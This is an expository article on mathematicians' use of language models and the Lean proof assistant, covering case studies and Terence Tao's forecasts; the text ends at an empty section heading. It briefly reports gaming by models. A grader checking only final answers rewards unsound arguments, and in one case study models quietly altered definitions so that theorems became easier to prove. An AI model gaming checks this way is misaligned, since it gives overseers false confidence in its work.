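# How mathematicians use language models and proof assistants, with Terence Tao's assessments

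## What do language models and proof assistants each do?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to reason and follow instructions. It can write a proof of a given theorem in ordinary mathematical prose or in a programming language, but the proof may look right and still be wrong. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or model has written in a precise language. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. They now often combine the two kinds of program, using Lean to check what a language model writes.

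As of December 2026, models write research-level proofs, some of which settle famous open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Models still make mistakes. About half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October were unverified at release, and three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error.

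Terence Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He uses both language models and proof assistants, and has led large projects in Lean. By autumn 2026 he was also telling audiences "We have to slow down"; *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) quotes the line from one of his talks.

### What a research proof is

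A proof is an argument that a statement follows from axioms and earlier theorems. Journals nearly always print informal proofs, which are written in prose and formulas and leave out steps that readers who know the field can supply. Anyone who doubts a step can, in principle, ask for more detail, down to single applications of the axioms and the rules of logic. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give the example of the mathematician Edward Nelson, who claimed in 2011 that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic, contradict one another. The claim was very far from what other mathematicians believed, but it caused no lasting dispute, because critics pointed to a subtle flaw and Nelson withdrew it.

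Before publishing a paper, a journal's editors send it to referees, experts in the area who report on whether it is correct and worth printing. Referees rarely expand every step. According to Klowden and Tao, minor and major mistakes are common in the literature, papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and less important results are not always checked carefully line by line. Readers rely instead on what the two call the "smell" of an argument. A proof smells good if it explains where the difficulty lies, which ideas are new and how the method resembles others that have succeeded. This has worked reasonably well with human authors, because people with poor mathematical intuition tend to leave superficial flaws that alert readers, while the errors of people with good intuition are mostly fixable.

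### How a language model writes a proof

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole proof with tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is therefore a product:

P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

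A language model computes the probability of a text without checking it against the axioms. Training on good mathematics makes true continuations likely, but the model can still produce a false step at any point in a long proof. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a 100-step proof would be entirely correct only about 37% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and some are easy to repair, so this calculation is only a rough guide to why longer proofs are more likely to contain an error.

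Errors in a language model's proof are hard to spot from the prose. Klowden and Tao point out that developers train models to produce text as close as possible to correct human proofs, so the superficial flaws disappear even where an error remains. Their example is an argument that looks flawless except that it asserts, midway through, that all odd numbers are prime. This makes checking harder for referees who rely on a sense that something is off. Liu advises mathematicians against publishing large amounts of generated work in areas they do not understand, because there it is hard to tell whether fluent work is correct.

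Tao (2024) recounts in *Machine assisted proof* that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave 120 as the value of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, then wrote out a step-by-step justification that arrived at the correct value, 92. To avoid such errors, current reasoning models do this working first. They write a long intermediate text, in which they can test a special case or abandon a bad approach, before giving an answer. Allowing a model more computing time when it is asked a question lets it do more of this working.

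Developers have also changed how they train the models. Earlier chatbots learned largely from people who marked answers as good or bad, and people can mistake fluency for correctness. In training on checkable answers, the model attempts many problems, a program checks each result, and the model is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. The program may compare a number with a known solution or run Lean on a complete proof. If it checks only the final number, a model that reaches that number through a bad argument earns the same reward as one that reasons soundly.

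The third addition is the harness, the software around the model that lets it run programs, search, call a proof assistant and check its own drafts. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. Yang-Hui He gives the example of finding the seventh decimal digit of 23/145, which is 6. A chatbot of three years ago would have guessed, with about a one in ten chance of being right, whereas a current system passes the division to a program.

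A harness can also have proofs checked and revised. In Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu describes, one agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas and a second agent referees it. The referee doesn't see the first agent's working, so it judges only the written proof. It returns a list of errors and gaps, and the two agents repeat the process until the list is empty. This catches mistakes that a single attempt would leave in, but the referee is also a language model and can accept a wrong proof.

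### How Lean checks a proof

Lean does not accept plausible prose in place of a formal proof. A Lean file contains definitions of its terms, then statements, then a formal proof of each statement. A short example with all three parts is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

On paper the proof takes two sentences. Let m and n be even, so that m = s + s and n = t + t for some integers s and t. Then m + n = (s + s) + (t + t) = (s + t) + (s + t), which is an integer added to itself, so m + n is even.

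The Lean version below follows the same steps as a worked example from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2024), with different names and a shorter ending.

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Loads the shared library, which contains the definition of `Even`. |
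| `theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)` | Names the theorem and introduces two integers, m and n. |
| `(hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :` | States the two assumptions and gives them the names hm and hn. |
| `Even (m + n) := by` | States the conclusion. The proof starts after `by`. |
| `obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm` | Unpacks the first assumption into an integer s and the fact hs, that m = s + s. |
| `obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn` | Does the same for n, with an integer t and the fact ht, that n = t + t. |
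| `use s + t` | Offers s + t as the number whose double is m + n. It remains to show m + n = (s + t) + (s + t). |
| `rw [hs, ht]` | Replaces m by s + s and n by t + t in that equation. |
| `ring` | Proves the resulting equation by the ordinary rules of algebra. |

The definition comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, where a is even if a = r + r for some r. If the seventh line of the table read `use s` instead, the remaining equation would be (s + s) + (t + t) = s + s. That is false unless t is zero, so `ring` would fail and Lean would report an error, whereas a tired reader might miss the same mistake in a prose proof.

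The five lines after `by` are tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. Each tactic generates part of a much more detailed proof, and the kernel, Lean's small core, checks that proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole. A faulty `ring` might fail on a true equation, but the kernel would still reject a bad proof of a false one. If the kernel accepts the proof, this exact statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Lean cannot check whether that statement is the one the mathematician had in mind.

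Mathlib covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal beyond, so users don't have to start from the axioms each time. It contains a theorem that proves the example above in one line, and Lean has a search command that finds it. The coverage is uneven, though. In January 2026 Mathlib still had no definition of the Bessel functions, which physicists use often, because nobody had added one.

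An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. If `sorry` replaced the five tactics, the file would still state the theorem and other proofs could use it, but Lean would treat the theorem as an assumption. This helps with planning: before the proof of November 2026, mathematicians could state the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, put `sorry` underneath and formalize results that depend on it. According to the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs, a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals any remaining `sorry`, even one in an earlier result.

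### From prose to Lean

Even the toy example required choices that the English sentence leaves open, such as which numbers the theorem is about. Research proofs require many more. In one of Tao's examples, mathematicians treat (A × B) × C and A × (B × C) as the same object for any three sets A, B and C. Most formal systems treat them as different objects, so someone has to prove that results about one carry over to the other. The "obvious" parts of an argument can take longer to formalize than the important ones.

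Tao's estimates of the extra effort that formal proofs require have fallen, although they do not all measure exactly the same thing. *Mathematics and Machine Creativity* (2024) cites his 2023 remark that Lean slowed his work by a factor of 25. In 2024 he estimated that a formal proof was about 20 times as hard as an informal one, and in March 2026 he and Klowden estimated that it takes five to ten times as long.

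Autoformalization, in which a model translates informal mathematics into a formal language, is the main hope for further reducing the work of formalization. The model has to translate both the statement and the proof, and Lean automatically checks only the proof. It returns an error if the proof has a gap, so the model can try again, but it may accept a file in which the statement's meaning has changed. For this reason, *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey Tao co-authored, treats autoformalization as a problem of specification rather than notation. In *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, Shum (2026), who is formalizing a probability textbook with AI agents, has a reviewer compare each formal statement with the passage in the book after Lean's check. The review is needed because an agent may have proved only a special case or moved the hard part into an assumption.

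Formalization has quickly become much faster. In 2024 Tao reported that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, expected his formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem to take at least five years. In September 2026, according to Yang-Hui He, Claude completed the formalization in eleven days and about 14 million lines, by a somewhat different route from the one Buzzard's team had chosen.

### Computer proof before language models

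Mathematicians have used computers in proofs for half a century. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Their argument relied on a program to check one property of each of 1,834 graphs. Haken's daughter checked hundreds of pages of related calculations by hand, and these turned out to contain several fixable errors. Benjamin Werner and Georges Gonthier formalized the theorem in 2005 in Coq, another proof assistant. The odd-order theorem, a result about finite groups with an odd number of elements, was first proved without computers, in 255 pages, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that formalizing it took six years. Davenport, Poonen and colleagues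 (2018) date the formalization to 2012 in the chronology in *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)*. The Kepler conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal balls. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with heavy use of computers, but the referees had such trouble verifying the work that the full proof appeared only in 2006. Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalize the proof, which he and 21 others finished in 2014.

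### Finding a proof and checking one

*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) reports that, after those eleven years of work, a single 2 GHz processor could verify the conjecture's main statement in about five hours. Finding a formal proof typically takes much longer than checking it. The computer only has to test whether the rules allow each step, so the work of checking depends on the proof's length and how much computation it contains. Whoever writes the proof has to choose the steps. With ten plausible tactics for each of the five lines in the even-numbers example, there would be 100,000 possible scripts, and with fifty lines there would be 10⁵⁰.

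The search may also never end. Jiang and colleagues describe resolution, a 1965 method that will eventually find a proof of any valid statement in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". If the statement is not valid, the method can run forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a search that is still running will eventually find a proof.

Checking a proof can still take a lot of work, however. One computer proof about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers with a² + b² = c²) took up 200 terabytes before compression. People with the right expertise have to check informal proofs, and a long paper may take them months. Following an argument is usually still easier than inventing it, but a model can now write new informal proofs much faster than referees can read them.

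## What do professional mathematicians use language models for?

Mathematicians use language models at every stage of a research project, from finding out what others have proved to proofreading the finished paper. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says he uses them for tasks that include proving and formalizing theorems, creating software, preparing teaching notes, and proofreading exams and drafts. Users still have to check most of what the models return, and the effort depends on the task. A program may test a numerical example in seconds, but anyone who wants to rely on a prose proof has to read every line.

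### Searching the literature

Mathematicians use language models to search the literature, often at the start of a project. They describe a problem in ordinary language, and the model returns theorems and papers that may be relevant, including some that use different terms for the same idea. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Igor Pak of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), calls ChatGPT "fantastic" at this. He says it finds connections that Google Scholar cannot, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning. Pavel Etingof's advice to young mathematicians, hosted by MIT, includes sample prompts, such as one that states a question precisely and asks for references. Etingof also warns against uploading unpublished material without the owner's permission.

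A model can cite a real paper that doesn't support its argument, so users check a reference by comparing the paper's theorem with the model's version. *Banach Lattices and Phase Retrieval* (de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, August 2026), a case study by five mathematicians, reports several problems with the models' use of sources. The models sometimes left out essential hypotheses of the theorems they cited, and they often reproduced known arguments without naming the source. In one case, all the reasoning in a model's proof of a major conjecture was correct, but the proof relied on an outside reference in which the mathematicians found a gap.

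### Running experiments and looking for counterexamples

Mathematicians often calculate examples before trying to prove a statement. They can describe the calculation to a model, which writes a program and, if the software it runs in allows, runs the program. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney told Quanta Magazine that an experiment that would have taken two weeks two years earlier now takes 20 minutes, although most of the time it doesn't work. Users can check a program by reading it, running it on cases with known answers and comparing the output with a rough estimate. These checks matter because a program can calculate the wrong quantity without producing an error message.

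Some of the case study's authors got their first useful result from a model in late 2024, with a calculation of this kind. They were studying the hot spots conjecture, which says roughly that the warmest point of an insulated object ends up on its surface. The conjecture is false in general, and a number S_d measures how badly it can fail in d dimensions. Earlier work had shown that the limit of S_d as d grows is at most √e, about 1.65. With GPT's help on a fairly routine computation, the group showed that the limit is also at least √e, so it equals √e.

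A single counterexample disproves a general conjecture, so finding one early can save weeks of work on a false statement. The user gives the model the conjecture with exact definitions, and the model proposes an object that might be a counterexample. The user then checks whether the object satisfies every assumption and violates the conclusion. According to de Dios Pont and colleagues, proposing concrete test cases was one of the models' strongest uses. One of their examples involves vector lattices, which are spaces whose elements can be added, scaled and compared in size. Some vector lattices are Archimedean, meaning roughly that they contain no infinitely small elements. A model helped the researchers find that a standard way of combining two Archimedean lattices can produce one that is not Archimedean.

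If the model finds nothing, the user has learned little, since the counterexample may lie outside the cases it tried.

### A session step by step

In October 2025 Tao used ChatGPT to help answer a question on MathOverflow, a website where mathematicians post research questions. The question was whether the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n (the smallest positive number that all of them divide) is always highly abundant. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number.

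For n = 4 the least common multiple is 12, and its divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28. Among the smaller numbers, 10 has the largest divisor sum, at 18, so 12 is highly abundant. To show that the pattern fails somewhere, one needs an n for which some smaller number has a divisor sum at least as large. The session went as follows:

1. Before involving ChatGPT, Tao had done a theoretical analysis which suggested that the pattern fails. To build a definite counterexample he still needed numerical parameters that satisfied certain inequalities.
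2. He asked for Python code that would search for a counterexample, planning to run and adjust it himself. The search would have taken too long, and its starting parameters would have doomed it anyway.
3. He changed his approach and had ChatGPT work through rough calculations in conversation, one step at a time, to find out which parameters were feasible. The model noticed several mathematical mistakes in his requests and fixed them before writing code.
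4. ChatGPT eventually produced a set of parameters.
5. Tao checked the parameters with a separate Python program. ChatGPT had written this program too, but it was only 29 lines long, so he could read all of it. Its output also agreed with the earlier rough estimates.

The calculations in the third step could be rough because Tao's proof relied only on the final parameters and the inequalities they satisfied. The checking program had to be correct, and because it came from the same model as the parameters, Tao's own reading of the code was an important safeguard.

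The Decoder reports that the session saved Tao hours of manual work. Tao said he probably would not have attempted the numerical search without the model and would have looked for a theoretical argument instead. The abandoned second step would go differently today because a model in a current harness can run its own search program and rewrite it if it is too slow, so the user doesn't need to guide each calculation as much.

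### Finding a method

If the examples support a conjecture, mathematicians next look for a way to prove it. They give the model the problem, with any partial results and failed attempts, and it suggests techniques. Jiang and colleagues report that in August 2026 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, proposed a division of labour in which the model contributes broad knowledge and explores many lines of argument, and the mathematician decides which to abandon.

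Ernest Ryu, an optimization researcher then at UCLA, worked in much this way in October 2025 on a problem dating from 1983. It concerned a variant of gradient descent, a standard method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. Yurii Nesterov invented the variant, in which the size of each step also depends on the previous steps. It usually reaches the bottom faster, but nobody had proved that it always settles there instead of overshooting back and forth.

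ChatGPT kept giving Ryu incorrect proofs, but the steps before the error were sometimes correct, so he put those into the next prompt. Quanta Magazine reports that he had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours over three days, and a proof of the full result a few days later. Ryu has since taken a job at OpenAI.

This procedure works only if the user can tell the good steps from the bad ones. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, said in the same article that many researchers stop using models because everything the models produce is slightly wrong. He prefers to ignore the bad ideas and use the good ones. He also finds the errors strange, since no trained person would make so many basic mistakes while also having subtle and original ideas.

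A model's suggestion can be useful even if the model cannot carry it out. In the hot spots project, the researchers spent several weeks trying to find the exact value of S_d, then asked GPT for ideas. It suggested combining three standard tools, which they had considered too simple to give a sharp result. GPT's attempt was completely wrong, but the researchers eventually used those tools to prove the upper bound they wanted. They did not get another new mathematical idea from a model until March 2026.

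### Proving lemmas

Most long proofs contain lemmas, smaller results that the author proves separately. In the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, researchers describe sketching an argument to an AI agent, as they might to a colleague, and getting back a formally written lemma and its proof. Agents can increasingly find a proof without a sketch, especially if the argument is standard in some area of mathematics. The researchers compare this to working with a "smart, broadly educated but occasionally error-prone colleague". Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, has also talked in an interview about proving lemmas with AI, according to Jiang and colleagues.

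The models' mistakes tend to be small and surrounded by correct mathematics. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, gives three typical kinds: the model slips an extra hypothesis into the argument, calls a construction natural without checking the compatibility this requires, or applies a theorem where it does not hold. Idrissi, who works at Université Paris Cité, gives any promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as confirmation, because different models can make the same mistake.

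Reading a generated proof closely can also help mathematicians with the next one. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues wanted to prove a statement about the ways of placing a sphere inside certain geometric spaces. Two mathematicians then at Google DeepMind helped them, using systems built on the model Gemini. The model first proved a simpler case, in an argument the group could follow line by line. From it, they saw how the general proof should work, so they sketched that proof and the model filled in the details. Vakil told Quanta Magazine he believed he would have found the proof given enough time, then said he wasn't sure.

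### Criticizing drafts and writing

Mathematicians also give models finished drafts and ask them to find errors, gaps and unclear passages. Ryu started with his lecture notes, where ChatGPT sometimes found a mistake in his reasoning or a simpler proof than his. This use carries little risk because the author can check each objection against the text and ignore the wrong ones. But it is dangerous to treat a clean report as proof that the draft is correct. In the case study, five separate agents approved essentially the same argument, which turned out to be completely wrong.

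Mathematicians differ most over whether to let models write their prose. Baker calls AI an amazing writing tool, but Idrissi is much less impressed with its mathematical exposition. In his experience, the models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing, so each paragraph looks reasonable but the text as a whole makes no progress. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, says he used ChatGPT for references and proofreading but not for writing. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer recommends a stricter routine for any text a model has contributed to. As Jiang and colleagues summarize it, authors should look for flaws in the argument, trace its sources, rewrite it in their own words, and disclose the use of AI if it materially affected the mathematics.

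### A case study from one research community

The case study above gives the fullest account of how these uses fit together. Its authors are Jaume de Dios Pont, Lukas Liehr, David Muñoz-Lahoz, Mitchell Taylor and Pedro Tradacete, who work in New York, Ramat Gan, Madrid and Zurich. It covers four to five months of work in 2026 and includes experiences that Tradacete's students reported. The group used GPT-5.4 and 5.5 from OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 from Anthropic, with a small amount of Claude Fable 5.

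Their subject is phase retrieval, the problem of reconstructing a signal from measurements that record its magnitude but not its phase. In crystallography, for example, a detector records how strong the scattered waves are, but not where each wave is in its cycle. If a function f fits the measurements, so does λf for any complex number λ with |λ| = 1, so one can at best recover f up to such a factor. Mathematicians also want the recovery to be stable, meaning that small errors in measurement cause only small errors in the reconstruction. In symbols, there should be a constant C such that, for all possible signals f and g,

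min over |λ| = 1 of ‖f − λg‖ ≤ C · ‖ |f| − |g| ‖

The left side is the distance between the two signals after adjusting by the λ that brings them closest, and the right side is C times the distance between their magnitudes. Banach lattices are essentially the spaces in which every symbol in this inequality makes sense.

De Dios Pont visited Zurich from 19 to 25 March, when he and his colleagues were working on the stability of phase retrieval for the short-time Fourier transform, which describes how the frequencies in a signal change over time. They had long thought about the problem and had reduced one case to a main lemma. Over several turns of conversation, GPT-5.4 proposed a strategy for the lemma but carried it out largely incorrectly. The mathematicians recognized that the strategy would work, guided the model through the missing details, and in less than 72 hours had a solution that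 Lean accepted.

They spent roughly six more weeks extending the result to other signals and to all dimensions. At each stage they gave the models the verified proof from the previous stage, worked out the next generalization with them and checked it in Lean. They estimate that writing the general proof by hand would have taken about as long, but they preferred working with the models and Lean because it was more instructive and enjoyable.

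The group used Lean mainly to catch errors in proofs that looked right. It was particularly useful in a paper on Gabor frames, a topic in signal analysis, where the counterexample they wanted came from topology. None of them was an expert in that field, so they developed the argument with GPT-5.4 and relied on a Lean proof to be certain of it. In another project, Liehr formalized a whole paper with almost no guidance, three months after he first used Lean. More experienced users then checked his work.

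Formalization sometimes improved the mathematics as well. The first paper the group formalized already had an informal proof, but one part was extremely difficult to put into Lean. While working with the models to simplify that part, the group found a second, more elementary proof, and they published both.

Proofs checked in Lean still needed human review. The models often changed definitions slightly in ways that made the theorems much easier to prove, so the authors carefully checked every final statement and the definitions behind it. In one case, Lean accepted a proof that none of them felt they understood. GPT-5.4 had quickly produced a technical construction, and the group had a formal proof of it within 48 hours. They then worked out why it was true, made it more general and looked for the sources of its ideas, which the model had left out.

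Language models often gave Tradacete's students a correct statement with a faulty proof. In one project, the researchers asked whether one property of a Banach lattice implied another, and suspected that the converse was false. The model correctly answered that the two properties were equivalent, but its proof was wrong. The researchers later found their own proof using some of the model's ideas. In another project, a model produced a complete and understandable solution after only a few attempts.

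De Dios Pont and colleagues write that most of the time the models made no progress and "just outputted nonsense". The models rarely produced anything reliable longer than five to ten pages, and a difficult problem often took months of discussion. They helped most on new questions, where the researchers were still developing their intuition, and much less on problems the researchers had been stuck on for years.

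Many errors came from false statements that closely resembled true ones. One model kept claiming that every weak*-convergent net in the dual of a Banach space is bounded. This is true of sequences but not of nets, which generalize sequences. A reader who remembered only the result for sequences could easily miss the error.

The study had no comparison group working without models, so it cannot show how much faster or better the research became. The researchers were also experts who knew which suggestions to pursue. A less experienced user might have rejected the March strategy along with its faulty execution, or accepted both. The group asked its students to first finish any projects that did not involve AI, so that they would get full credit for them. When students used AI in a paper, they had to disclose how they used it, identify their own contribution and explain the arguments aloud.

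### How use has changed

Much of this use is very recent. When Williamson began preparing a public lecture in early May 2026, he felt he needed several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes be useful in research. A few months later he wrote that a large share of working mathematicians used them routinely, for everything from checking grammar to proving theorems. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Avigad also writes that many mathematicians now routinely use ChatGPT and Claude for help with proofs.

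Proving has changed more than any other use. Literature search and programming were already useful in 2025. In *Math and AI*, Althoefer (2025) listed proofs among the uses that November, but called them "little proofs" that might save a few hours. By September 2026, Baker was proving and formalizing new theorems with AI. Jiang and colleagues note that Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist in Geneva, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription in an interview published in December 2025. Eight months later, in *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote that leading models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. He says their knowledge covers his whole field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs.

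Faster proofs do not speed up a whole project by the same amount. The pseudonymous author dynomight estimates a productivity gain of about 50% in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Choosing what to prove, organizing the results and explaining them still take time, and the models are worse at some of these tasks. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Quanta Magazine that he spent about two-thirds of his working time using AI. According to a March 2026 article from OpenAI, Tao uses AI for more mathematical tasks than he did a year earlier.

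These individual reports come mostly from people who chose to write or talk about AI, and may not be typical. Researchers have tried to measure use more systematically from what authors disclose in their papers. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) opened every new preprint in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September 2026, recorded whether each had a statement about AI and what it said, and set out to contact some of the authors. A much larger study by Jin, Ke and Sui, which Jiang and colleagues cite, covers 32,944 mathematics preprints from 1 March to 20 August 2026 and classifies AI use from the authors' disclosures.

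Both methods count only declared use, so the counts are likely to be too low. An author who asks a model for a lemma and doesn't mention it is counted as a non-user. Statements also vary in detail. "AI was used" could refer to help with spelling or with the main proof.

### What mathematicians disagree about

Some mathematicians have made the models part of their normal work. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine tasks and checks its output independently, according to Jiang and colleagues. Idrissi sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem, though he would still not be satisfied with a proof that didn't show him why the result was true.

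Duminil-Copin worries about what researchers lose when a model solves a problem quickly. His example is from percolation theory, which studies how connected clusters form in a random network. An infinite cluster appears once the probability of a link passes a critical value, and the field's most famous conjecture is that there is no infinite cluster at exactly that value. He tried for years to prove it and failed, but through those attempts he met his main co-author in percolation theory. Work on a related version of the problem also led him and two colleagues to revive a method from the 1980s, which later helped solve many other problems. He now expects AI to prove the conjecture first. A young researcher who reads that proof will learn the answer without having gone through the failed attempts.

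Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India, describes a more personal loss in his essay *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He has used substantial AI help in a few of his papers and says this feels different from discovering an idea himself. He is also excited about the mathematics AI may make possible, and used ChatGPT to help organize and draft the essay.

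Others object to the technology itself. Ng (2026), a doctoral student, in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, opposes using language models because of their environmental impact and the conduct of the companies that make them. Woit (2026), in *Some Notes on AI*, quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze as saying that AI's influence is already "strongly negative, for humanity, for democracy, and for the planet". These objections would remain even if the models became more accurate. Idrissi shares some of these environmental, economic and political concerns but still uses the models extensively in his research.

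## What has Terence Tao said these tools can and cannot do?

Tao has made public predictions about computers in mathematics since 2014, usually with reasons and sometimes with a date, so readers can check them. His predictions about everyday research have held up well, although some tools arrived years earlier than he expected. He was too cautious about famous open problems. In March 2026 he doubted that an AI working alone could settle them, but by the end of November models had produced, or helped produce, solutions to two of the most famous.

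### Forecasts from 2014 to 2024

On a panel with four other prize-winning mathematicians in November 2014, Tao predicted that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds and that computers might check the results instead of referees, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). He imagined software that would convert a paper into a formal language and report an error wherever it could not follow a step. His remarks met with disbelief, but large Lean projects and autoformalization now come close to what he described.

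In 2023 Tao predicted that by 2026 AI would be a trustworthy co-author for mathematicians who used it correctly. When the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel reminded him of this in the March 2026 interview *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, Tao said he was "pretty pleased" with the forecast. The condition about correct use is important. That month, the phase-retrieval researchers found GPT-5.4 a useful co-author, but their trust in the result came from their own repairs and from Lean.

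Tao made a more detailed forecast in 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*. Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy, who had recently co-founded xAI with Elon Musk, had told the interviewer that within two to three years machines would be better than any human at finding proofs. Tao thought this "a little bit aggressive". He expected AI to be a great co-pilot in three years. A mathematician who believed a step was true, but couldn't see why, could then ask the AI to prove it.

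Tao was cautious partly because language models were then poor at suggesting connections between areas of mathematics. He said that of ten suggestions, one might be interesting and nine rubbish. He also saw no sign that AI was better than people at breaking a hard problem into easier ones, which is one of the first things a mathematician has to do with an unsolved conjecture. He thought the models had too little to learn from, because published papers contain finished proofs, whereas the most valuable record would show someone trying an idea, finding that it doesn't quite work and fixing it.

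The co-pilot was available well before 2027, since Ernest Ryu was using ChatGPT in much this way on his optimization problem by October 2025. Tao had also imagined 20 people and several AIs proving a big theorem together, each contributing small formal pieces. He thought this was many years away because formalization was so painful, but the phase-retrieval group did something similar on a smaller scale about two years later.

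Wu and Szegedy's forecast looks better now than it did in 2024, because models have since proved theorems that everyone who tried had failed to prove. It is harder to say whether models are better than any human at finding proofs in general, because nobody has compared them with humans across a representative set of research problems.

In September 2024 Tao tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on difficult mathematics. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) quotes him as saying that using it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". He seems to have held a similar view six months later. At an OpenAI event in March 2026, the moderator recalled that Tao had compared the models to a very ineffective graduate student a year before. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that the comparison had been fair.

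Tao later described to Patel a difference that the comparison leaves out. A supervisor spends time on a weak student because the student learns from it, but a model that starts a new session retains nothing from the last one.

### The 2025 article and Michael Harris's criticism

In *Machine-Assisted Proof* (Notices of the American Mathematical Society, January 2025), Tao expected machines to take over pages of routine calculation. He also described an AI that would formalize a result as its author explained it in ordinary language, asking questions when something was unclear. He thought large collaborations might become common, with "project managers" who would draw up a blueprint that splits a proof into small linked statements, so that other contributors could work on single pieces without understanding the whole.

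Part of his evidence came from neural networks other than language models. Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster had trained a network to find approximate solutions to a partial differential equation, which relates a function's rates of change in several variables. During training, a program measures how far the network's function is from satisfying the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Tao thought this approach had great potential.

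The mathematician Michael Harris responded in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*. He granted that Tao made "a pretty good case" for paying attention to AI, and mostly criticized what Tao's article left out.

Harris mainly objected that Tao wrote about AI as if it developed by itself. Tao saw no reason why such automation would not be "achievable as technology advances". Harris thought this wording hid the people who decide what to build. He identified them as technology companies and the investors and governments that fund them, and said they want profits and military advantage. He also disliked the corporate phrase "project manager", when Tao could have written "orchestra conductor" or "choreographer".

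Tao hoped that the division of labour would let people without advanced training contribute to research. Harris answered with the example of Gaspard de Prony, who organized calculation on an industrial scale and reported that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. On this view, dividing the work may produce many people who do routine tasks and few who understand the mathematics. Harris also noted that the article omitted the environmental costs of AI. He would require grant proposals for mechanizing mathematics to state how much energy and water the projects would use and how much carbon they would emit.

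Tao had partly answered the first objection in a London lecture, which Harris also discusses. He said that universities could not compete with private industry on the largest models, and suggested that public money could pay for research on models small enough to run in a lab. His forecast about automation also turned out to be right, but that doesn't answer Harris, because an accurate forecast can still leave out who is making it come true.

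Since then Tao has moved closer to Harris on the role of companies. Klowden and Tao describe a "Faustian bargain" in which market competition pressed people to adopt AI before they had weighed its drawbacks, and they acknowledge that the technology consumes finite resources. Unlike its strongest critics, they think it is too late to withdraw the technology, and that strict regulation now would mostly stop good uses such as scientific research. Harris's request about energy still seems reasonable. In October 2026 Tao wrote of problems that resist "massive computational expenditure", and a figure for that expenditure would help readers judge both the energy use and Tao's claim.

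Others criticized the same article for being too cautious. One Twitter user called it out of date before January had begun, and Szegedy said Tao seemed out of touch with what was coming soon. Szegedy's target for a superhuman AI mathematician was 2026. Harris found such timelines absurd, but Szegedy was closer to the truth about the speed of progress than Harris or Tao.

### Spring 2026: cheap ideas and slow checking

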